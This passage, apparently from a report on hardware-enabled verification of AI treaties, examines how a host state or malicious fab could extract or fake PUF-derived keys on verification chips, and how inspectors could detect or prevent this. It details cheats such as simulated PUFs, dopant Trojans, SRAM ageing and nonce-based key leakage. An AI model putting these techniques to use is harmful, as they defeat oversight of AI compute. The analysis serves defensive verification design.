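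| Ring speed and key registers (Lohrke and colleagues) | FPGA, 60 nm | Laser microscope, positions known | One ring's speed and 8-bit test keys | Yes |
| Oxide-breakdown cells (Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues) | Test chip, 28 nm | Electron microscope, after removing the metal layers | 1,503 of 1,504 bits | No |
| Stored key (Krachenfels and colleagues) | FPGA, 20 nm | Heating laser, 5 hours of practice images | All 256 key bits located, with perfect prediction in most runs | Yes |
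| Registers (Mitard and colleagues) | FPGAs, 28 nm | Laser or radio-frequency analyser, one measurement | Secret bits | Yes |

Most of these targets were FPGAs or older microcontrollers, and several held circuits the researchers built themselves. None was a hardened security chip made on a current process.

### When a state owns the data centre

Flashbots proposes calling a chip insecure if the reward for breaking it approaches the cost. It estimates that a precise electron microscope costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that other attacks take several months of expert work. Krachenfels and colleagues cite a laser set-up that costs about 100,000 dollars. These sums may deter a thief but not a state that wants to hide a large AI training run. Flashbots also suggests estimating the cost of an attack by offering a bounty that rises until someone claims it, but a state that had broken the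 chip would not claim it.

A state can also practise on chips it is willing to destroy. All chips of one model have the same layout, so a method that works on those chips should work on the rest. Krachenfels and colleagues needed 100 or more images with different known keys, and a PUF chip has only one key, which nobody can set. But the signing circuit may accept test keys, and a state could practise on that circuit. If the state's own industry made the chip, the state already has the layout, and a hidden Trojan that disabled a sensor or the masking would make the attack even easier.

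The method can still work if it misreads a few bits, because the attacker can check guesses against the public key. If an image gives a 256-bit key with at most five wrong bits, an ordinary server could test all of the roughly nine billion candidates within days.

The number of chips the host state can sacrifice depends on who counts them. If the host's factory makes them, it can produce extra ones for the laboratory. If the rival supplies a fixed number and both sides keep a register, the host must explain every missing chip. If a chip has to report every hour, someone would also notice if it were under a microscope for a day. The most dangerous time is therefore before installation, when nobody expects reports, so the states should keep chips under joint seal until they are installed.

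If every chip has a different key, a host that extracts one key can forge that chip's reports and read data that other machines encrypt for that chip, but it learns nothing about the other chips' keys. This is a large improvement on products in which every device has the same key. Krachenfels and colleagues describe such a shared key as the main reason to attack a single device. The benefit of separate keys disappears if the chip also holds an important secret shared by every chip of that model, such as one that lets it request a certificate.

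Even a single key could be politically useful. If a chip reports a violation, the host could extract that chip's key, publish it, and argue that anyone might have forged the report. To guard against this, the rival could immediately deposit a cryptographic hash of each report with a neutral party, as evidence that the report existed before the key became public.

The host would probably need many keys to hide something big. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that, for verification, it is enough that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the host has to break 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 50 at random and can always recognise an attacked chip, they have about a 0.5% chance of missing all 1,000. If the host needs only ten keys, they will miss all ten about 95% of the time. So each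 chip should watch only a small share of the machines, and chips should check one another where possible.

An attacked chip is hard to recognise, because many of these methods leave it working and the radio-frequency method does not open its package. Evidence of an attack would have to come from a seal around the whole circuit board, or from an enclosure that itself acts as a PUF.

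## How a malicious fab could fake or bias a PUF

A fab can build or handle a chip so that it knows the chip's key without needing a laser microscope to read the key out. Someone who examines only the chip's outputs may never be able to tell. There are five main ways to do this.

| Cheat | What the fab changes | What the chip's outputs reveal | Other possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated PUF | Replaces the PUF with a function whose secret seed it knows | Nothing, if the noise looks natural | Extra or rerouted circuitry |
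| Biased cells | Alters layout or doping so that cells lean towards known values | The same lean on every chip | Very small physical differences |
| Pre-aged cells | Wears the cells during testing until they start with chosen values | Very little | Oddly stable cells, or hours of unexplained testing |
| Recorded PUF | Nothing | Nothing | A copied file |
| Later leak | Alters the circuits or code that handle the finished key | Often nothing | The altered circuit or code |

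Recording is probably the easiest, and it works on a perfectly genuine PUF.

### Replacing the PUF with a secret function

The crudest way to fake a PUF is to inject a key and disguise it as the PUF's output. An SRAM PUF with 1,920 cells supplies 1,920 start-up bits, or 240 bytes. The fab could generate 240 random bytes, hide them in memory on the chip and keep a copy. No statistical test could find a flaw in these bits, because they would be truly random.

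A fab that makes many chips would probably prefer to remember one secret instead of a long list, and a strong PUF has too many responses to store anyway. Both problems disappear if the fab uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed calculation whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The standard cipher AES can serve as one. The fab picks a master secret M and gives each chip the seed

s = F(M, serial number),

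and the chip computes bit j of its "PUF" as F(s, j). The fab can recompute every bit of every chip from M and the serial numbers. Rührmair and van Dijk, in *PUFs in Security Protocols*, call such a device a simulatable PUF. Their paper, from 2013, treats it as one of the easiest bad PUFs to build.

The case that nobody can detect the fake rests on the definition of a pseudorandom function. Suppose an examiner had a practical test, T, that could tell fake chips from real ones. Anyone could then use T to break F:

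1. Take a sealed box that contains either F with a random secret seed or a truly random function, which chooses each answer by coin flips.
2. Ask the box for the start-up bits of an imaginary chip, and add the occasional errors that a real PUF makes.
3. Run T on the result.

If the box is truly random, T receives exactly what an ideal PUF would produce. If the box contains F, T receives what the fake would produce. So T's result also identifies the contents of the box, and it does so exactly as reliably as T identifies fake chips:

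|P(T outputs "fake" for a fake chip) − P(T outputs "fake" for a real chip)| = T's advantage against F.

No feasible calculation has more than a negligible advantage in telling a good pseudorandom function from a random one, even if the examiner chooses the inputs. Cryptographers have tried for more than two decades to find a calculation that does this for AES, without success. Guessing the seed is also impractical, since even an enormous search of 2⁸⁰ seeds would find a 128-bit seed with a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion. The same argument covers tests that compare many chips, because F also generates the seeds.

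A fake PUF can copy the faults of a real one. To imitate a cell that starts as 1 on 60% of chips, the chip can take a 16-bit number from F and output a 1 if the number is below 39,322, which is about 60% of 65,536. The fab can measure its own genuine PUFs to learn which biases and error rates to imitate. The proof still works, because T is given the output of the same imitation, run on either true or pseudorandom coin flips. The proof assumes that the imitation matches real silicon, which depends on the fab's engineering.

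With a key-generating PUF, the examiner normally sees even less than the proof allows, because the PUF bits never leave the chip.

Rührmair and van Dijk considered having a trusted authority distribute a list of a genuine PUF's responses as a fingerprint. They concluded that this largely fails, partly because an attacker can add hidden hardware to a PUF without changing its responses. They also argued that if someone could cheaply certify that a PUF is honest, the same method could certify an ordinary chip with a stored key, making PUFs unnecessary. This argument is only partly right for a verification chip, because the host could still photograph the stored key in a certified chip while the power was off.

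### PUFs that remember, transmit or wait

A bad PUF can also be a real PUF with extra circuitry. Rührmair and van Dijk describe one that logs every challenge in a hidden memory. It answers normally until its maker enters one secret challenge, then outputs the log. With 64-bit challenges, an examiner who tried a million random ones every second for a year would have about a 1 in 580,000 chance of finding the secret one. On a chip that makes keys, a similar circuit could store the PUF bits and release them on a secret command.

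Other variants send data out by radio, or change their behaviour after a set time or on a signal. No test before installation can rule out a change that happens later. The most extreme variant, which Rührmair and van Dijk call a marionette PUF, forwards each challenge to its maker and returns whatever answer the maker chooses. Shielding blocks this communication only while the shield is in place, so it would help at a joint enrolment but not during the years the device spends in the host's building.

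They argue more generally that if a protocol depends on some property of a PUF, someone can almost certainly build a device that lacks the property but looks the same from outside.

### What cryptographers have proved

Most formal work on malicious PUFs is about strong PUFs that two distrustful parties pass between them. The central task is oblivious transfer, in which a sender has two secrets and a receiver picks one to learn. The sender must not find out which one the receiver picked, and the receiver must learn nothing about the other secret. Two parties who can do this can also compute any function of their combined private data without showing that data to each other.

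Early proofs assumed that every PUF was genuine. *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions* (Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues, 2013) dropped this assumption. In its model, an adversary may hand over any device with the right inputs and outputs, including one with a memory and hostile code, as long as the device can't contact its maker afterwards. The paper proves that two parties can still securely carry out any joint computation under standard cryptographic assumptions. The parties should rely only on PUFs that they made themselves or got from a source they trust.

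PUFs were appealing partly because they might make such assumptions unnecessary. Dachman-Soled, Fleischhacker and colleagues established when this is possible in *Feasibility and Infeasibility of Secure Computation with Malicious PUFs* (2014). If malicious PUFs can have memory, oblivious transfer is impossible without other assumptions. In their proof, a cheating party uses some PUFs that run code it knows, so it can compute their answers after giving them away. It uses others that log challenges, so it can learn what the other party asked. The PUFs then offer no more protection than a public random function, which is known to be insufficient for oblivious transfer. In any protocol that relies on such PUFs alone, either the sender can guess the receiver's choice noticeably better than chance, or the receiver can learn both of the sender's secrets at least two thirds of the time.

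| What a malicious PUF can do | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remember, but not contact its maker | Standard cryptography | Any joint computation is possible (Ostrovsky and colleagues) |
| Remember | None | Oblivious transfer is impossible (Dachman-Soled and colleagues) |
| Run any code, but not remember | None | Any joint computation is possible (Dachman-Soled and colleagues) |
| Let its maker choose each answer | Any | The PUF adds nothing (Rührmair and van Dijk) |

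Later papers worked on both defenses and attacks. In *Unconditional UC-Secure Computation with (Stronger-Malicious) PUFs*, Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues looked for protocols that need no other assumptions, even against more capable malicious PUFs. Rührmair's *On the Security of PUF Protocols under Bad PUFs and PUFs-inside-PUFs Attacks* added attacks that hide one PUF inside another.

A verification chip doesn't need oblivious transfer, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it directly. But bad PUFs are still a threat to a chip that generates its own key pair, because such a chip is meant to remove the need to trust the manufacturer. Rührmair and van Dijk suggest that bad PUFs are irrelevant to key storage, because in the usual set-up the manufacturer reads the key at the start and everyone already has to trust the manufacturer. They acknowledge in the same passage that a manufacturer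 who uses a simulatable PUF can later impersonate the device.

The positive results are also less useful than they look, because the theory's conclusions depend on whether a PUF has a memory, and an outsider can't determine that from its answers.

### Shifting cells through layout and doping

A fab could leave the SRAM in place and bias each cell towards a known value, for example by making one of its two pull-up transistors slightly wider. The pattern of favoured values could look random, with as many 1s as 0s. The helper data would still leak as much of the key to the fab as it does with any other bias of the same size.

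This is the easiest of the five cheats to detect. The fab prints every chip of a design from the same set of masks, the stencils for each layer, so each cell leans the same way on every chip. A shared 60% lean lowers the average difference between two chips from 50% to 48%. If examiners can read 1,920 cells on each of 32 chips, chance will rarely move the average by more than 0.1 percentage points, so a drop of two points would be obvious. If examiners can't read the cells, the public helper data from several thousand chips may be enough, because when the design uses a repetition code, they can tell from that data which cells in a block agree.

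The fab would have to alter each chip separately to avoid a shared pattern. Helfmeier and colleagues altered one chip with an ion beam, but altering 10,000 this way would be very slow.

A fab can do more damage with a few changes to the circuits that process random bits. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed how to do this by changing the doping of existing transistors, without adding gates or wires. The wrong doping can fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1. One of the two designs they altered was the random number generator used in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*.

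Becker (2013) describes the design in a set of slides. The generator stores two secret 128-bit values, a key k and a counter c. For each output, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES under k. The Trojan fixes every bit of k and all but n bits of c, so the output depends on only n random bits, and the fab knows the rest. With n = 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible states instead of 2²⁵⁶. The output still passes the randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards institute, because AES turns even similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

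The altered generator also passes the chip's built-in self-test. In that test, the chip loads a fixed input, generates 512 bits and compares a short checksum of them with a reference value. Many different 512-bit strings have the same checksum, and the slides show the Trojan producing wrong bits whose checksum is still correct. For security reasons, this self-test is the only functional test of the generator. A verification chip faces the same trade-off, because closing the test connections protects the secret but also prevents testers from finding a Trojan.

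The same Trojan would work against the Sanctum processor, which gets its 128-bit secret from a random number generator and uses the PUF only to mask it. A similar change to the register that holds a PUF secret would leave the PUF cells unaltered but reduce the key to 32 unknown bits. One processor core generating 30,000 key pairs a second could try every possibility in about 40 hours, checking each against the chip's public key.

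Becker and colleagues showed that such a change is possible, but they noted that there had been no reports of hardware Trojans in practice.

### Looking for repeated keys

A key with little entropy can give itself away by appearing twice, as the injected keys in Estonia did. If N chips each have a key chosen at random from 2ⁿ possibilities, the expected number of matching pairs is

N(N − 1)/2 ÷ 2ⁿ.

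With 100,000 chips, there are about 5 billion pairs. If the keys hold only 32 bits of entropy, there are 4.29 billion possible keys, so the expected number of pairs with the same key is about 1.2.

| Entropy of each key | Expected repeats among 10,000 chips | Expected repeats among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 3.0 | 298 |
| 32 bits | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 40 bits | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 64 bits | Almost none | Almost none |

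Comparing the public keys at a joint enrolment takes almost no effort, but even with an average of 1.2 repeats, there is a 31% chance of seeing none. With 10,000 chips, examiners would almost certainly miss a 32-bit key. A fab could also choose 40 bits, which a state can search easily but which would probably produce no repeats in either batch.

Examiners can test a random number generator far more thoroughly than a PUF, because one chip supplies as many outputs as they want. Standard tests don't use this advantage well. A million-bit sample contains only about 7,800 blocks of 128 bits, so even with n = 32 the chance that any block repeats is less than 1%. Goll and Gueron (2016), in *Randomness Tests in Hostile Environments*, found sequences with only 2²⁹ possible values that passed both the NIST tests and DIEHARD, another well-known set. They then devised a detection method that is feasible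 even when n is 64, and used it to rule out the Trojan that Becker and colleagues had described. Simply looking for repeats at n = 64 would take roughly 2³² blocks, or about 69 gigabytes of output. A PUF gives one key per chip, so the same search would take billions of chips.

A fab can defeat both searches by giving each chip its own seed. If it derives each chip's 256-bit key from a master secret and the serial number, no realistic number of chips would produce a repeat, yet the keys have zero entropy to the fab. A generator that runs AES from a full-length seed known to the fab would also produce no suspicious repeats. Repeats are therefore good evidence of a fault or a clumsy cheat, but their absence is very weak evidence that the fab is honest.

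### Planting start-up values by ageing

Holding a value in an SRAM cell wears the cell so that it becomes more likely to power up with the opposite value. A fab could use this effect to write a pattern into a genuine PUF during testing without changing the design.

*UnTrustZone*, by Mahmod and Hicks, showed how well such writing works, although it studied a different threat, in which an attacker makes secrets in a chip's memory leave an imprint and then reads them from the memory's start-up values. The method worked on 13 devices from eight manufacturers, with up to 98% accuracy. On a SAML11, a microcontroller sold for its security features, Mahmod and Hicks held data in memory at 85 °C and about four times the normal core voltage. Heat at the normal voltage had almost no effect. The table shows the share of bits they recovered from the start-up values on that chip and on a second one.

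| Hours of stress | SAML11 | LPC55S69 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2% | Not reported |
| 4 | 90.7% | Not reported |
| 8 | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| 24 | Not reported | 88.0% |

In a more detailed test on the SAML11, about half of the cells already favored the desired value. About 94% of the cells that had to flip did so. In the rest, the natural mismatch was too large for the stress to reverse.

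A fab could tolerate these errors because the public helper data would correct the planted pattern as it corrects a noisy reading of the PUF. After two hours of stress, 11.8% of the SAML11's bits were wrong. If the errors are independent and the chip uses the fifteen-cell repetition code, the fab would recover the whole key for about 98.6% of chips. After eight hours on the LPC55S69, it would get about one block in 128 wrong on average, and could find the mistake by testing guesses against the public key.

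The imprint partly fades, mostly in the first few days. Mahmod's slides, *Exploring Dual Edges of SRAM Data Remanence in SoCs*, report an error of about 10% even after a month. A pattern imprinted by the fab would therefore probably last until a joint enrolment.

This tampering would also be hard to detect. *Invisible Bits* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2022) proposed using the effect to smuggle messages past inspectors, and reported that adversaries could not tell chips with messages from clean ones. In Mahmod's slides, a clean chip had an average start-up value of 0.500 and a correlation between nearby cells of 0.001. An ordinary message raised these to 0.537 and 0.502, which is easy to spot. With an encrypted message, the values were 0.501 and 0.008. A fab would naturally plant pseudorandom bits, which look like encrypted data.

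The stability of the cells, which neither measurement covers, may be the better clue. About 10% of the cells in a fresh SAML11 sometimes started as 0 and sometimes as 1. Under stress, all of these cells settled firmly on the value the stress favoured, and the few cells that became unstable were ones that had resisted the stress. A planted PUF might therefore be suspiciously reliable, but deliberate burn-in has the same effect, so a fab could offer that as an innocent explanation.

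*Unlocking Hidden Secrets* (Tisha, Odom and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could give examiners another test. The researchers wore out both sides of each cell equally by storing all 1s and then all 0s at 100 °C, in alternating two-hour periods for 12 hours. This approximately restored the natural start-up values, and comparing the readings from before and after revealed the data that had left the imprint. Examiners could do the same to a few sample chips and check whether an unusual number of cells changed. The signal may be weak, though. The researchers recovered only 21% of a stored image from one copy. They reached 99% by combining 32 copies, but combining chips would not work if the fab had planted a different pattern on each one.

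A fab that can write to the memory for hours can usually also read it, which takes less than a second. So planting makes sense mainly if the fab wants to compute every key from one master secret or give two chips the same key.

### Recording the PUF, or leaking the key later

The fab needs only a test connection to a PUF to record it. The recordings for 100,000 chips with 1,920 cells each would take up 24 megabytes, and the helper data would correct any differences between a recording and the later enrolment reading. The chip is still genuine afterwards, with the right circuit, natural noise and a key that nobody chose, so an examiner would find nothing in it. Any evidence would be in the factory, as a copied file, a test log entry or an employee's testimony.

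Alternatively, the fab can ignore the PUF and arrange for the finished key to leak. The signatures themselves can carry it. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the chip signs the hash z of a message with its private key d by picking a fresh secret number u. The signature consists of r, which the chip computes from u, and

v = (z + r·d)/u,

where all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Anyone who knows u can rearrange this to get d = (v·u − z)/r. If u came from a random number generator with only 32 bits of entropy, the fab could find it by trying every possibility, and a single signed report would be enough to give away the key. The signature would be perfectly valid. Signature schemes that compute u from the private key and the message avoid this particular leak, and examiners can load a known test key into a sample chip and check that its signatures come out as they should.

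A leak can also look like carelessness. If the start-up code left the private key in one place in the SRAM instead of erasing it, the host could keep the chip in that state under stress until the key left an imprint. Mahmod and Hicks did this with an encryption key on the SAML11, in memory that the attacker was not supposed to be able to access. They recovered that memory with 97.2% accuracy. At that error rate, a 128-bit key has about 2²³ candidates, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds.

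### What makes cheating difficult

Noise is the main technical obstacle to simulating a PUF. The proof that outputs cannot expose a fake applies only to the kinds of behaviour the fake imitates. Examiners with sample chips can cool them, raise the supply voltage slowly or wear them out, and look for the changes that physics predicts. If they stress a real SRAM while it holds a known pattern, most of its cells will later power up with the opposite of the value they held. A fake would have to track temperature, voltage and stored data for every cell to reproduce these effects.

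The fab can avoid some of these tests by leaving the visible memory genuine and feeding the key circuit from a hidden seed. Examiners would then need to check that the key really depends on the memory, for instance by ageing a sample chip so much that a genuine one could no longer rebuild its key. A chip with a hidden seed would still rebuild its key, unless the fab had anticipated the test and designed the chip to fail too. A chip with a dopant Trojan that leaves 32 PUF bits in use could pass the test without a faked failure, because its key does depend on the PUF.

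A fake PUF is also harder to keep secret when more people have to know about it, because any of them could leak it. If an independent team designs the chip and sends the fab a finished layout, somebody at the fab has to add the fake's circuitry without disturbing the timing of the surrounding circuits, and somebody has to get it past the software that compares the masks with the layout. Changing the doping adds no wires, but it still requires altered masks, and the engineers who monitor the process may notice that some transistors behave unexpectedly. These obstacles are much smaller if the design team is part of the plot, because the back door is then in the official design and every later check will confirm that the chip matches it.

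Selecting chips at random, as at a joint enrolment, raises a cheating fab's risk of being caught. But it works only against cheating that leaves evidence in the chip, and recording the PUF's output leaves none. Recording takes only a handful of people on the test floor, equipment they already use and less than a second per chip.

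## Ways to trust a key when the fab is not trusted

Buyers who don't trust a fab can examine sample chips for signs of cheating. They can also make the key depend on a secret the fab never had, so the fab can't compute the key from what it knows. Only the second method helps against a fab that recorded the PUF's responses, because recording them leaves no trace in the chip.

### How many chips to sacrifice

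Reading a chip's raw PUF bits exposes its key, and imaging its transistors destroys it, so examiners have to work on a random sample. Suppose the fab has altered a share p of a large batch, and examiners always recognise an altered chip. The probability that n random chips are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching the cheat, this has to be below 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of chips altered | Sample needed | Sample needed if examiners miss half of the altered chips they see |
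|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

In a smaller batch, the sample can be a large part of the total. If 10 chips out of 10,000 are altered, examiners have to test about 2,590.

A change to the masks normally appears on every chip, so examining one chip is enough if the examiners can recognise the change. But a set of masks can hold many copies of a small chip's layout, and a fab that changed one copy in a hundred would alter 1% of the chips. A fab that plants start-up values by ageing the memory works on one chip at a time, so it can make p as small as it likes.

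Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, outlines how such sampling could work. The maker registers every chip publicly, and a public source of random numbers picks the samples. After the examiners publish their results, another draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers. The notes reject the simpler idea of letting the operator buy spare chips and test them itself, because the operator may be working with the maker.

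Two states can make a fair draw by combining their secret numbers, as at a joint enrolment. Outsiders might also want proof that the draw was fair. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to provide it. A quantum computer answers a fresh challenge and posts the result to a public ledger before anyone could have faked it.

The workshop notes leave some problems open. An examiner could falsely accuse the fab, and a half-dissolved chip can no longer sign a message to show which chip it was. To guard against this, experts from both states could check each chip's tag against the register and then examine the chips together. An examiner could also skip the examination and report that all is well. Flashbots suggests slipping deliberately altered chips into the sample to catch this, but that would need the maker's help.

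### What the raw bits can show

Examiners can open the test connections on sacrificed chips and read the PUF as often as they like. Reading is quick, so they can do this for even 2,995 chips. They can then look for a bias that all the chips share and check whether one chip's start-up values help to predict another's.

Two unrelated chips with 1,920 unbiased cells agree in 50% of positions on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If neighbouring chips on a wafer agreed in 55% of positions, one pair would be enough to raise suspicion. Detecting 51% agreement with similar confidence would take about 21 pairs. Such a weak pattern would do little harm, because even if the fab could predict each cell correctly 51% of the time, a 128-bit key made with the fifteen-cell repetition code would still have about 117 bits of min-entropy.

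Examiners can compare every pair of chips in a sample, so they don't have to trust the fab's records of where each chip sat on its wafer. A sample of 299 chips contains 44,551 pairs, and it is very unlikely that any of them would agree in 56% of positions by chance.

These comparisons can rule out any serious pattern that examiners test for, but they cannot detect a PUF that computes its bits from a secret seed.

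A less destructive approach uses a chip's ring oscillators as sensors, since nearby circuitry affects their speed. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis, measured networks of these oscillators on a 28-nanometre process and developed a statistical test to distinguish a Trojan from normal manufacturing variation. The test classified every chip correctly. A buyer could test every chip this way and still use them all, but the thesis tried the method on only one benchmark Trojan. A fab that knows where the sensors are could also choose a Trojan that barely affects them.

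### Imaging the transistors

Examiners can also compare a chip with its layout file, the drawing from which the fab made it. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this on four complete chips from successive process generations. One team made ten changes to each chip's layout file, and another had to find where the genuine chip no longer matched it. Changing the files avoided the expense of making altered chips.

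The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the bottom layer with an electron microscope. Software stitched the photographs together, lined them up with the layout and cropped out an image of each logic gate. It then compared every gate with another of the same type and looked for gates where the layout showed only filler, which fills unused space. The main clue was the pattern of vias, the small vertical contacts that connect the transistors to the wiring above.

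| Process | Gates and fillers | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million gates and fillers. All three misses were replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip. The false alarms are a small problem because a person can check a few hundred suspicious gates. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

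Time is a bigger problem. The 28-nanometre chip took about 40 hours to examine, including four for the analysis, although the area examined was just under one square millimetre. At that rate, examining 299 such chips would take about 16 months with one microscope or seven weeks with ten, and examining 2,995 would take nearly 14 years with one. This favours a small, simple verification chip. It also favours testing the examiners as Puschner and colleagues did, with a secretly changed layout file, because that needs no altered chips.

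Puschner and colleagues suggested that better microscopes and software could reduce the misses. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images and confirmed part of this. They averaged the via positions over as many as 50 copies of each gate type to remove noise, and then found all 40 changes. But they also found gates that do different things and have identical vias, so comparing vias would not tell them apart even in a perfect image. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, although some of its pairs were very close.

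Nearly all of these lookalikes are logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two inverters for buffers in a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. The change made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected keys. They tested this only in simulation. On a verification chip, a similar swap might disable the gate that blocks the PUF readout after start-up.

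Designers can remedy this by leaving out every gate type that has a lookalike, so that a swapped gate always looks different from the intended one. For the 28-nanometre library, this meant excluding nine types and increased the chip's area by only 0.013%. The libraries of more advanced processes may need more exclusions. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as gates shrink, but they had only one library at 28 nanometres and none below it.

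Other kinds of tampering would not show up in these images. The photographs cover only the bottom layer, so they would miss a change confined to the wiring above. They also do not show doping, which Becker and colleagues changed to weaken Intel's random number generator. Some electron microscopy can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be extremely costly. Wear used to plant start-up values would not show up either, because it doesn't change the shape of a gate.

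Both studies also assume that the layout file can be trusted. To rule out a back door put there by the designers, someone has to check the layout against the readable code that describes the chip's logic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this check as an open research problem. The check is also harder because, according to Flashbots, fabs' confidentiality agreements usually prevent designers from publishing layouts, and the most advanced process with open design data was a 130-nanometre one. Two states could negotiate confidential access, but they would need the fab's consent.

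### Adding a secret that the fab never had

If the fab might know everything about the PUF, the states can add another input when they generate the key. Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues did this in *True2F* (2018) for the small USB devices that people use to log in to websites. They assumed that the device might contain a preloaded key, and had the user's web browser take part in making a new one.

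The method relies on private keys that add together. A private key is a number x, and its public key is gˣ, where g is a public element of a mathematical group. Computing gˣ from x is easy, but finding x from gˣ is infeasible if the group is large. Multiplying two public keys gives the public key for the sum of the private ones, since gˣ × gʸ = gˣ⁺ʸ. With an inspector in place of the browser, key generation works as follows:

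1. The inspector picks a random secret y and sends the chip a hash of y and some random padding. This fixes y without revealing it.
2. The chip picks its own secret x, for instance from its PUF, and commits to it by sending X = gˣ.
3. The inspector sends y and the padding. The chip checks them against the hash and takes x + y as its private key.
4. The inspector computes X × gʸ and rejects the chip unless its public key is exactly that.

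A toy example uses powers of 2 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The remainders repeat every 11 steps, so the private keys are numbers modulo 11. If x is 3, the chip sends 2³ = 8. If y is 4, the inspector multiplies 8 by 2⁴ = 16 and gets 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The chip's private key is 3 + 4 = 7, and 2⁷ is also 128.

The chip must send X before it sees y. Otherwise, it could start from a private key k that the fab already knew and send X = gᵏ⁻ʸ, which would pass the check. Once X is fixed, a random y makes the sum x + y random, even if the fab chose x. Without the hash in the first step, the inspector could see X and then try many values of y until the public key had some pattern it wanted.

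Two states can each act as inspector and add a secret of their own. The private key is then x + a + b, where the host knows a and the rival knows b. Neither can compute the key without the other's secret, even if its own fab supplied x. Each state has to deliver its secret over a private cable in the shielded enclosure. Encrypting the secret for the chip would not protect it, because the fab may know every key the chip has at that point.

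But the PUF cannot regenerate a secret that came from outside, so the chip has to store the secret in some form while the power is off. Suppose it encrypts the sum with a key from its PUF and keeps the result in ordinary memory. A fab that recorded the PUF knows that key, so if the fab's state can copy the memory, it can decrypt the sum without knowing a or b.

The method's value therefore depends on whose industry made the chip. If the rival's did, the rival may know the PUF but cannot read a memory inside the host's building, so the host is well protected against forged accusations. If the host's did, the host has both the recording of the PUF and the memory, and the rival gains very little. Storing the secret in fuses inside the chip would force the host to use a laboratory to read it, unless the host's fab had also built in a way to read the fuses.

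Dauterman and colleagues exclude this situation from their guarantee. They accept that a malicious device could reveal all its secrets to a thief who enters a secret "magic input". A host whose own fab made the chip is in the same position as that thief.

### Splitting the key between chips from rival fabs

The outside secret would be safer in another chip from a different manufacturer. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) presents Myst, a system built on this principle. Several chips from different manufacturers each hold a share of the private key, and they sign together without ever putting the shares in one place. As long as one chip is uncompromised, nobody can learn the key or forge a signature, even if nobody knows which chip that is.

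To make a key, each chip i picks a random share xᵢ and computes its public share Yᵢ = g^xᵢ. The chips exchange hashes of their public shares, then reveal the shares and check them against the hashes. The joint public key Y is the product of all the public shares, and the private key is the sum of the xᵢ. Without the hashes, a malicious chip could wait to see the other public shares, multiply a public key of its own by the inverse of their product, and submit the result as its share. The other shares would cancel out, leaving the chip's own public key as the joint key, so it could sign alone.

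Myst uses Schnorr signatures, which add together in the same way. For each message m, the chips do the following:

1. Each chip picks a fresh random number rᵢ and sends g to the power rᵢ. The product of these is R.
2. A hash of R and m gives a number e.
3. Each chip sends sᵢ = rᵢ − e·xᵢ. The sum of these is s, and the signature is s and e.

A verifier computes gˢ × Yᵉ. The terms with e cancel in the exponent and leave the sum of the rᵢ, so the result should be R. The verifier hashes the result with m and checks that the hash equals e. A chip must never use the same rᵢ for two messages, because anyone could then subtract its two answers and solve for its share of the key.

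The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three. Signing took about 517 milliseconds regardless of group size, because the chips work in parallel. It also required 169 milliseconds of preparation, which the system can do in advance. All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures a second. Each additional chip in a group added about 90 milliseconds to key generation, which happens only once. These delays would easily be short enough for a verification chip that signs a few reports an hour.

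The security proof covers only a small, fixed number of signatures. Cryptographers have since found ways to forge Schnorr signatures of this kind when an attacker can open hundreds of signing sessions at once. Preparing many random numbers in advance makes this possible. For each report, the chips in a treaty system should therefore exchange hashes of their random values before revealing the values, as they do for key shares.

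Mavroudis and colleagues estimate that if each fab has a probability p of being compromised, a group of chips from k fabs is safe with a probability of 1 − pᵏ. Three fabs with a 10% risk each would give 99.9%. This assumes that the risks are independent, which is optimistic for fabs that buy the same design blocks or send their chips to the same testing company. The smart cards also ran the same software, so a back door in it would have affected all three chips in a group. Mavroudis and colleagues explicitly trust the people who write the software, but two rival states would each want to write it for their own chip.

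### One chip from each state

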